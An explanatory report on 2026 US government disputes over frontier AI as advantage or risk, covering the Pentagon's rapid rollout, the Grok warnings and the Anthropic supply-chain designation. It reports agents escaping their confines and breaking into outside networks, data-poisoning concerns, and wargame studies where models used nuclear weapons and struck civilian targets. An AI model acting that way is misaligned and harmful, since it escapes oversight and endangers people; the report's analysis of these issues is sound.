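# Government divisions over frontier AI as advantage and as risk, and their effect on national security adoption

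## Two arguments about frontier AI inside government, and the offices involved

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these include the newest systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are some months behind. Frontier models write software, summarise documents and answer scientific questions. As "agents" they also carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments want these abilities for military and intelligence work, but they also worry about what others could do with the models, whether the models behave as intended, and how far a state should rely on the companies that own them.

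The "advantage argument" here is that a government must adopt frontier models quickly or lose ground to rivals. The "risk argument" is that a model, its misuse or dependence on its supplier is dangerous enough to justify limits. Few officials hold only one of these views, and both can appear in a single sentence of an official text. President Trump opened Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by declaring that advanced AI capabilities "make our Nation stronger" but also "introduce new national security considerations". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

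### One skill, two uses

The two arguments are hard to separate in the case of software flaws, because defenders and attackers find them in the same way. For example, if the programmer of a web server forgot to check the length of incoming messages, an overlong one can spill into parts of the computer's memory where it doesn't belong, and someone who crafts the message carefully can make the machine run commands of their choosing. To find such a flaw, a model reads the code, guesses where a check is missing, and writes a test message to see whether the program fails. The work differs only after that, when a defender writes a correction, called a patch, or an attacker turns the failure into a working break-in, called an exploit.

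A defender has to patch every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine, so a model that finds flaws by the hundred favours whoever has it first and acts on the results faster. This reasoning is behind the part of the June order in which Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the security agencies and industry to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches.

Test scores also show both an advantage and a risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's civilian centre for testing AI models, has a benchmark of 285 difficult hacking challenges. In the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them and China's DeepSeek V4 solved 32%. That is a comfortable American lead in a race with China, but GPT-5.5's score is also a measure of the hacking ability a spy would gain by stealing the model.

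### The advantage argument

The argument starts from the premise that rivals will deploy AI whatever the United States does. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), addressed to the national security agencies, Trump wrote that competitors had continued to deploy military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". If that is right, American restraint does not remove any danger and only changes who has the better tools. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a newspaper article from August, reports that more than 1,300 AI workers have called for slower development and that people inside the administration respond by asking, "What about China?"

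The second step is that the lead is short. The usual round figure is six months, and the best-documented official estimate is CAISI's, which put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI assumed that a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It fitted that formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, gave each model a single ability score, and compared the scores with release dates. DeepSeek V4 scored level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

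On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the gap was closer to two months. Eight months is the more believable figure for that spring, because CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing results and kept some of them private. But in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world that month on one widely used index but had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The gap seems to be larger in hacking, though CAISI based Kimi K3's hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wide.

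A short lead makes delay itself a risk. In the 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the goals that its makers and users intend.) The CIA's old buying process supports his case for speed. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in a June speech, published by the agency as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), that the process took up to 24 months on average to acquire a new technology, then at least nine more for a security assessment. With a lead of eight months, an agency on that timetable would give its officers a model roughly two years after Chinese developers had matched it.

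That is a strong argument against three-year procurement but a weaker one for skipping tests, because nobody has shown that a few weeks of testing noticeably harms a military, and benchmark scores are a poor measure of battlefield value. Those who make the argument less often mention that wide and hasty deployment may shorten the lead it is meant to exploit, if Chinese companies catch up partly by theft or by "distillation" (training a model to imitate another model's answers). This is why both sides of the dispute cite China.

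### Three risks that officials run together

Officials who speak of "AI risk" may have any of three dangers in mind.

One risk is hostile use, in which the model works as designed but someone uses it to do harm. In August 2026 the administration told the largest American developers that it would review new models for their power to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance*. The review exempted open models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run and alter them. Britain's AI Security Institute is especially worried about these models, which nobody can recall once they are published. In The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it warns that their growing hacking skill creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has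 expressed a similar fear, naming Claude and GPT as tools that make it easier to turn software flaws into weapons.

Unreliable or uncontrolled behaviour is a different risk because the model goes wrong in the hands of a friendly user, so keeping it away from China doesn't fix the problem. The failure might be an invented fact in an intelligence summary or an agent that acts outside its instructions. By August there were reports of agents escaping their confines and breaking into outside networks on their own. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as continuing to do so when conditions change. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour toward chosen objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct the system. A system can have one of these properties without the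 others. For example, an agent that finishes every task but that its operator can't interrupt is reliable but not controllable.

Another concern is dependence on a private supplier. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a customer for technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from", in an assessment published with one by Michael Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. A supplier could alter a model, withdraw it or refuse certain uses. Concern about refusal led the Pentagon to ban Anthropic, which had declined to drop two limits on military use of its models.

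The distinctions matter because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. If a company keeps the technical means to shut down a misbehaving model, people worried about uncontrolled behaviour will see a safeguard, while those worried about dependence will see a "kill switch" in private hands. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to rule out such a switch, by contract or otherwise. The government could hold the controls itself, but this works only if it employs people who understand the model well enough to use them. Similarly, buying from several companies reduces dependence on each supplier but increases the number of systems that need testing. The memorandum blurs the categories by demanding that "no commercial entity or adversary" be able to disable a system that American forces rely on, although a supplier enforcing contract terms and an enemy using malware pose different problems.

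### The offices and what they tend to want

**The Pentagon** fights wars and buys the equipment for them, and it strongly favors the advantage argument. Hegseth has called barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Of the three risks, the department takes dependence most seriously, because commanders don't want a vendor deciding which lawful missions can go ahead.

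**The National Security Agency (NSA)** is part of the Pentagon. It gathers foreign signals intelligence, often by exploiting flaws in other countries' systems, and protects classified American systems by closing flaws in them. Both jobs give it reasons to want the strongest hacking models and to deny them to everyone else. Its officials argued for keeping Anthropic's restricted Mythos model during the ban. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test top models. The claim that it is the only one is hard to reconcile with CAISI's published evaluations, unless it refers to classified work.

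**CAISI** is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, it is industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial models, and the administration's AI Action Plan also directs it to evaluate Chinese models. American companies work with it voluntarily, so it has to keep their goodwill, which inclines it toward measurement and shared methods and away from bans.

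**The Bureau of Industry and Security**, also in Commerce, licenses exports of goods, software and know-how with military uses. Licensing controls who gets a technology but not how it behaves, so the bureau tends to see AI as a problem of hostile use and of rivals catching up. Its best-known AI controls cover advanced chips. Critics say these controls push Chinese buyers to the black market or to domestic substitutes.

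**The Director of National Intelligence** heads the intelligence agencies and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Jay Clayton has held the post since August 3, 2026, according to ODNI's *Leadership*. The office receives reports of what rivals are building and stealing, which can support either argument. In October Trump put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, and Clayton's brief now covers domestic technology and economic questions as well (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

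**Three White House offices** shape the rules. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promotes American research and industry and usually argues for speed. He has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The National Cyber Director coordinates the defence of networks and so has a stake in patching them before attackers arrive. The Office of Management and Budget controls spending and writes the rules for civilian agencies' use of AI. When agencies asked in April 2026 whether they could use Mythos, the office replied that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

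**Congress** supplies the money and passes the annual defence authorisation act, through which it can write limits on military AI into law. It has no single position. Nguyen argues that the power to set those limits belongs to Congress, because a presidential memorandum leaves the executive to interpret "lawful" for itself. Compulsory testing would likewise need a legal basis other than Trump's June order, which states that it authorises no mandatory licensing of new models.

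### Both views in one speech

Ratcliffe's June speech shows that one office can hold both positions. Recalling talks with the president's security and economic advisers, he said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". A few sentences later, in the CIA text, he said, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive." He warned against waiting for a risk-free approach, which he said does not exist, and boasted of nearly 400 acquisitions in six months.

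Ratcliffe's statements are consistent if he has different risks in mind. The nuclear comparison concerns power in hostile hands, which is a reason for a spy agency to want AI before its rivals have it. His promise to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct" concerns unreliable behaviour, which he treats as tolerable. That seems fair for software that sorts documents, but it is less obvious that anyone could correct course after an agent went wrong on a foreign network. The nuclear comparison is also weak because, as *U.S. military wants AI dominance* points out, only governments held the first nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI, sell it widely and discover many of its powers along the way.

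### Why offices split

The standard academic account of such disputes is the bureaucratic politics model, which the political scientist Graham Allison developed in a 1969 article and in *Essence of Decision* (1971), both about the Cuban missile crisis. Allison argued that a government rarely acts like one person weighing pros and cons. Officials with different duties see different parts of a problem, want different things and bargain, and the resulting policy may be one that none of them would have chosen. The model's slogan is "where you stand depends on where you sit". An anonymous administration official described a close example to Axios in April 2026, saying that the Energy Department wants Anthropic's models because it fears a Chinese attack on the power grid, while the Pentagon resents a supplier telling it what to do.

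The theory explains less when a president takes a personal interest. Stephen Krasner made this objection in 1972, noting that presidents choose the heads of these offices and decide whose advice counts. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post and had it report to him and his chief of staff, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) recounts. Officials' personal dislikes can matter as much as their duties. Axios reported that key officials regarded Anthropic's leaders as "woke doomsters" and that some relished punishing the company, even as a Defense official admitted that the talks continued only because "these guys are that good". A military's mission should make it want the best AI model available but also resist a vendor's conditions. The theory can explain either choice after the fact, which is a reason to be careful about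 using it to predict one.

### Main events, October 2024 to December 2026

- **October 24, 2024:** President Biden signs National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in the national security agencies.
- **January 23, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which makes American AI "dominance" official policy.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **January 9, 2026:** Hegseth orders the Pentagon to deploy new models within 30 days of public release.
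- **April 2026:** Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Civilian agencies seek access while the Pentagon's ban on the company stands.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release.
- **June 5, 2026:** Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces Biden's memorandum.
- **Summer 2026:** The administration imposes an export control on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lifts it after 18 days.
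- **July 16, 2026:** Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- **Mid-July to mid-August 2026:** The Air Force tells contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1. Within a month they learn that they can disregard the instruction for now.
- **October 4, 2026:** Trump names Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force, days after announcing a voluntary accord with AI companies.
- **Early December 2026:** The NSA warns publicly that organisations should upgrade their encryption.
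- **December 5, 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic announce that their researchers independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.
- **December 6, 2026:** VandeHei reports that the administration had asked AI laboratories to pause such research.
- **December 8, 2026:** The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

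## The Pentagon's fast rollout of commercial models

At the Pentagon, the view of frontier AI as an advantage prevailed. About 80,000 people there were using commercial AI in December 2025, and more than 2 million used it in a single week of September 2026. The department also signed agreements to run frontier models on its classified networks. Hegseth's strategy of January 9, 2026 ordered a fast rollout, but most of the models arrived later than he ordered. There is much more public information about how many people use the models than about what anyone tested beforehand.

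### The January 2026 memorandum

In the six-page Department of War strategy, Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force "across all components, from front to back". He told staff to rebuild each process as they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time, rather than just adding AI to existing work. He named seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. One of them, GenAI.mil, is a website that gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial models. Others are much closer to combat, such as Agent Network, which is meant to produce AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it).

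Under the best-known deadline, the latest models are to reach users within 30 days of public release. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange this with suppliers and made it "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. The rule favours companies that can push updates onto government networks quickly. It doesn't require the newer model to do a given job better than the one it replaces.

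Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring, and the security approvals known as authorisations to operate. He tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and an office that refuses to share data has seven days to justify itself. Air University reported that in a speech three days later he promised the same wartime approach to "people and policies that block this progress".

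The board can't waive requirements that Congress has written into law. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, by Navy engineering officer Sean Courtney, is a guide for programme managers who have to satisfy both the 30-day rule and binding requirements in the 2026 defence authorisation act. But the board can waive the Pentagon's own internal instructions, which are the basis for much of its testing practice.

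Hegseth told the department to use only models whose suppliers set no policy limits on lawful military work. He gave contracting officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, a demand that soon led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The same paragraph bans models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026), security writer Jackie Singh objects to pairing the two requirements. Singh argues that suppliers can easily meet the "any lawful use" clause because most of a model's refusals come from removable layers around it, such as a filter that reads each request first. That probably understates how much companies train the model itself to refuse, but a contract can certainly cover the filters.

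Hegseth used the word "race" throughout and "arms race" once, in a paragraph about modular software. The unclassified text doesn't mention China or give evidence of what any rival has fielded. Singh fairly objects that the race is simply assumed. Singh's further claim that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning goes too far, because CAISI has estimated an eight-month American lead. But CAISI compared models, and Hegseth was writing about how fast a military adopts them, which has no comparable public measure.

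The premise that every delay is a loss to an enemy shifts the burden of proof onto officials who want another month of testing, rather than those who want to skip it. By September, the Pentagon's top AI officer was applying the same logic to calls for slower AI development in general, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

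Hegseth's choice of metrics may have more effect than his rhetoric. The AI office has to track deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", and future funding is to depend mainly on usage and impact. The only test he ordered of a model's answers was a benchmark for "objectivity". He asked nobody to report error rates, so project leaders have a strong reason to add users and little reason to look for failures.

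### From contracts to desktops

In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI, and in July it added Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million for "frontier AI projects", according to DefenseScoop. GenAI.mil opened on December 9 with Google's Gemini for Government. A senior Army official, quoted in the Lexington Institute's *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*, recalled that when the announcement appeared on their screens, colleagues wondered "if our computers had been hacked".

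The department said that Gemini looks up documents before answering and checks its answers against Google Search to "ensure outputs are reliable" (DefenseScoop, 2025). Looking things up reduces invented facts but can't ensure reliability, because a model can misread a document or retrieve an unreliable one. Some early users complained that the department's older AI tools were more advanced, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, published by SOAA, an association of special operations veterans.

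Use of the Pentagon's AI platform grew quickly anyway. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in June 2026 that 1.5 million personnel were using it (DefenseScoop, 2026). He blamed the starting figure of 80,000 on unclear rules about what staff could do with AI, and said "we just blew through that" (The Next Web, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

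These figures don't all count the same thing. The Department of War says on its website that 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil in its first six months, a total that counts someone who logged in once the same as someone who depends on it. September's figure of 2 million in one week is much stronger. The department also says the platform has cut many tasks "from months to days", but it has published no independent study of those savings.

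Most of the work is administrative. OpenAI's product supports planning, policy and logistics documents, and a person familiar with the company's work gave travel forms as an example (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Users also build their own agents for repetitive tasks, and had made more than 100,000 by April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

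Classified networks followed a separate track. In February 2026 xAI reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok model in classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement at the end of that month, after a few days of negotiation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal rushed and began posting amendments within days, as Singh recounts. Google agreed in April to "all lawful use" of Gemini, including classified work, on terms reportedly looser than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). By late May the Pentagon had such agreements with eight companies, which Goargula AI News (2026) lists as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Buying from so many suppliers fits Hegseth's demand for replaceable parts, and a department that has just lost one supplier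 has an obvious reason to want it. (Trump's June memorandum added procurement rules of its own.)

### Four days, or seven months

One anonymous Pentagon official, cited in *U.S. military wants AI dominance*, said that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The official didn't name the version or say whether "integrated" meant available to everyone or only to a few testers.

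Other releases took much longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent several weeks in preview on GenAI.mil before its full release in April. The Pentagon announced in February that ChatGPT was coming, and in June the expected date was early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*). It arrived on August 31 "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Grok, which had been due in early 2026, arrived the same day.

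Both accounts can be true, because security officials mainly approve the place where a model runs. A supplier whose cloud is already approved can probably add a new version within days, while a newcomer has to go through the whole process. Hegseth's orders don't seem to have shortened that process much. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that Microsoft got GPT-4o cleared for classified use in January 2025, about eight months after OpenAI released it. In 2026, ChatGPT reached an unclassified platform nearly seven months after the announcement.

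### Who tests, and what they test

No single office certifies that a model is fit for classified work. The Pentagon sorts cloud services into "Impact Levels" by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 covers secret information, and officials use "Level 7" for more highly classified networks. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, examines a cloud service and grants it provisional approval. An authorising official at the organisation that will use the service then reviews the evidence and signs an authorisation to operate, accepting the remaining risk. Intelligence agencies have their own authorising officials for the most secret networks. Hegseth wants all these officials to accept one another's approvals quickly instead of repeating the work.

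This process deals mainly with access, encryption, logging and leaks. Fortune (2026), for example, notes that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment. These protections are useful, but a model can pass all these checks and still invent a fact in an intelligence summary. Finding such errors requires testing the model on the work it will do.

The Pentagon's independent authority on such questions is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge whether a weapon works in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He described the lost functions as redundant and forecast savings of more than $300 million a year. The office mostly oversees major weapons programmes and might never have examined a chatbot for office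 work, so the cuts should not be blamed for anything that has happened on GenAI.mil. They will matter more if projects such as Agent Network put models into combat systems, which fall within the office's remit.

### The warnings about Grok

Grok is the one case in which officials' doubts about a particular model became public. Senator Elizabeth Warren first questioned xAI's contract in September 2025, citing the model's hateful output and Musk's access to Pentagon data while he worked for the government, MeriTalk reported. In a letter to Hegseth of March 15, 2026, Warren (2026) cited newer Wall Street Journal reports that a classified NSA review had found security concerns with Grok that other models didn't share. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said it was more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone plants false or biased material in the data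 a model relies on so that its later answers go wrong. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for civilian agencies, had also raised concerns.

The Journal also reported that the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had written internal memos about Grok's safety and had stepped down partly because safety had become "an afterthought". Warren's last question was whether the department had put Grok through any test and evaluation process, "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts". She asked for an answer by March 30.

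Most of this evidence reached Warren through one newspaper's anonymous sources, and the NSA's review remains classified, so outsiders can't tell how serious the flaws were or whether xAI later fixed them. The department made its public case for Grok with the August release, when it cited the model's clearance at Impact Level 5 and an official told Vincent that "a diverse suite of AI capabilities" would help troops "act with confidence". The clearance is relevant to Warren's question about leaks, but neither statement addresses poisoned data or the NSA's findings. Grok's long delay was probably caused by a shared bottleneck in security approval rather than by the warnings, since ChatGPT was also late and arrived on the same day.

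### Models in simulated crises

The Pentagon is pursuing language models for war planning as well as for travel forms. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a 2025 project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, in which language models draft operational plans and simulate possible courses of action for American commands in Europe and the Pacific. This use makes it relevant how models behave in simulated conflicts, which researchers have studied in quite different ways.

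In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 or so options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

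Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options involving a concession. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and won none of its four matches against other models. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won six of eight. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

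*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a less realistic but more controlled test. It varied the country and wording of 151 short scenarios to make 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM). Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose actual use in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

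That looks very different from Payne's results, and repetition explains some of the gap. A model that picks nuclear use in 2% of independent decisions will pick it at least once in about a quarter of 15-turn games, since 1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26. The rest probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models had assigned personalities and a score, and played to win against an opponent who was also escalating, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for advice on a single decision. A military trying to predict a model's behavior should worry that the model's answers depend so much on the format of the question.

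The same model can also give different advice on the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. This is a little less alarming than it sounds, because a model that favours one answer 85% of the time will give that answer in all five runs only 44% of the time (0.85⁵), and the tests used a setting that deliberately leaves some randomness in the answers. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which is harder to excuse. Greater consistency did not necessarily mean greater restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Pentagon users had received in April, was the most consistent of the eight models and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

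Drinkall studied the choice of targets rather than nuclear thresholds. In 90 simulated conflicts across three regions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all struck civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so the choice of supplier mattered a great deal. All three models tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on. These models are old by late 2026 standards, and their successors may or may not have the same faults.

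The experiments used general-purpose models without the documents, instructions and extra training that a military contractor would add, and no staff officer reviewed the models' decisions. Drinkall expressly declines to predict how adapted military systems would behave. Payne and Jensen and colleagues also had no human players for comparison, so we can't tell from their figures whether a model is more warlike than a general. Jensen and colleagues do cite an earlier wargame of a crisis between the United States and China, which found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The studies establish that a model's conduct in a crisis varies with the version, the framing and sometimes chance, which a security clearance doesn't measure.

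### Whether speed costs safety

No public data compare failures in models that the Pentagon fielded quickly with failures in those it fielded slowly, so the case against Hegseth's deadline rests on how testing works. Results for one version don't carry over to the next, and several suppliers each release new models every few months, so testing has to be continual. But Hegseth has halved the office with the most experience of testing independently.

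Fast updates can remove an old model's flaws sooner, and testing a new language model needn't take long. Each model in the nuclear benchmark answered 47,570 prompts, and software scored nearly all of the answers. A laboratory could repeat that on a new model in days, and could finish even earlier if the supplier gave it access before release. A 30-day deadline therefore allows some kinds of serious testing, provided that somebody is responsible for doing it and has the power to stop a release. Hegseth's strategy lets a board waive tests but doesn't make anyone responsible for running them.

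Tests with real users take longer because staff have to learn when to distrust a tool, and benchmarks don't measure whether they have. Hegseth's 30-day rule applies equally to tools used for travel forms and for draft war plans. Knowing when to distrust the tool hardly matters for a travel form, since someone will notice the mistake, but an officer under pressure may not notice a bad assumption in a war plan.

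## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

On March 3, 2026, Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain as a danger to national security, although the military was already using the company's Claude models in its operations. He did so after Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for "all lawful purposes". He issued a designation under each of two similar laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which is still in force.

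### The work Anthropic was already doing

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through the software contractor Palantir, according to federal judge Rita Lin's *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. In March 2025 they also began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July the company won its frontier AI agreement with the Pentagon. Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what happened next.

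Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training the model to refuse some requests, running filters that can step in during a conversation, and making customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the government version, the filter can't block anything and only records a risk score that Anthropic can't see. The usage policy for the military was also looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits on military networks or of seeing whether anyone broke them.

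### The two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

The dispute matters because existing law leaves room for both activities. Agencies can lawfully buy many kinds of commercial data about Americans, for example, and a model could combine scattered records into profiles of millions of people, which no human staff could do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On weapons, Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban systems that choose and strike targets themselves. Amodei objected to using Claude in such systems because he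 thought it was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could kill the wrong people.

Pentagon officials objected less to the limits than to a company setting them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later described a December 4 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but it would require a commander in a crisis to ask a vendor for permission.

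The dispute worsened after the American operation of January 3 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about how its technology was used. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about the operation "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The government's files don't show whether the executive was asking about ethics, legality or Claude's ability to do the task.

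### The break

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national security. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to use, while invoking the act would treat it as essential.

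Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, but that it "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

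The paperwork came after Friday, February 27. Michael finished a four-page memorandum explaining the risk on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Anthropic received it on Wednesday, March 4. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

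### Two laws and two designations

Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the two designations rest on separate legal authority. Differences in wording between the two similar statutes decided much of the litigation.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passed in 2010 for the Pentagon | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for agencies generally |
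| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What an agency can bar | Products and services for national security systems | Its contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for its work |
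| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Status in late November 2026 | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 and in force |

Neither law covers everything Hegseth announced on February 27. Section 3252 doesn't let him exclude a company from other agencies' work or make defence contractors stop dealing with it on unrelated business. The government's lawyers conceded that his ban on "any commercial activity" had no statutory basis and did not defend it.

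They also told the California court that the Section 3252 designation was limited, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. It applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project. Contractors could keep using Claude for commercial customers and other agencies. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a military national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. Allowing this last use is odd if the fear is sabotage, because a sabotaged model could do serious harm by writing flawed code for such a system.

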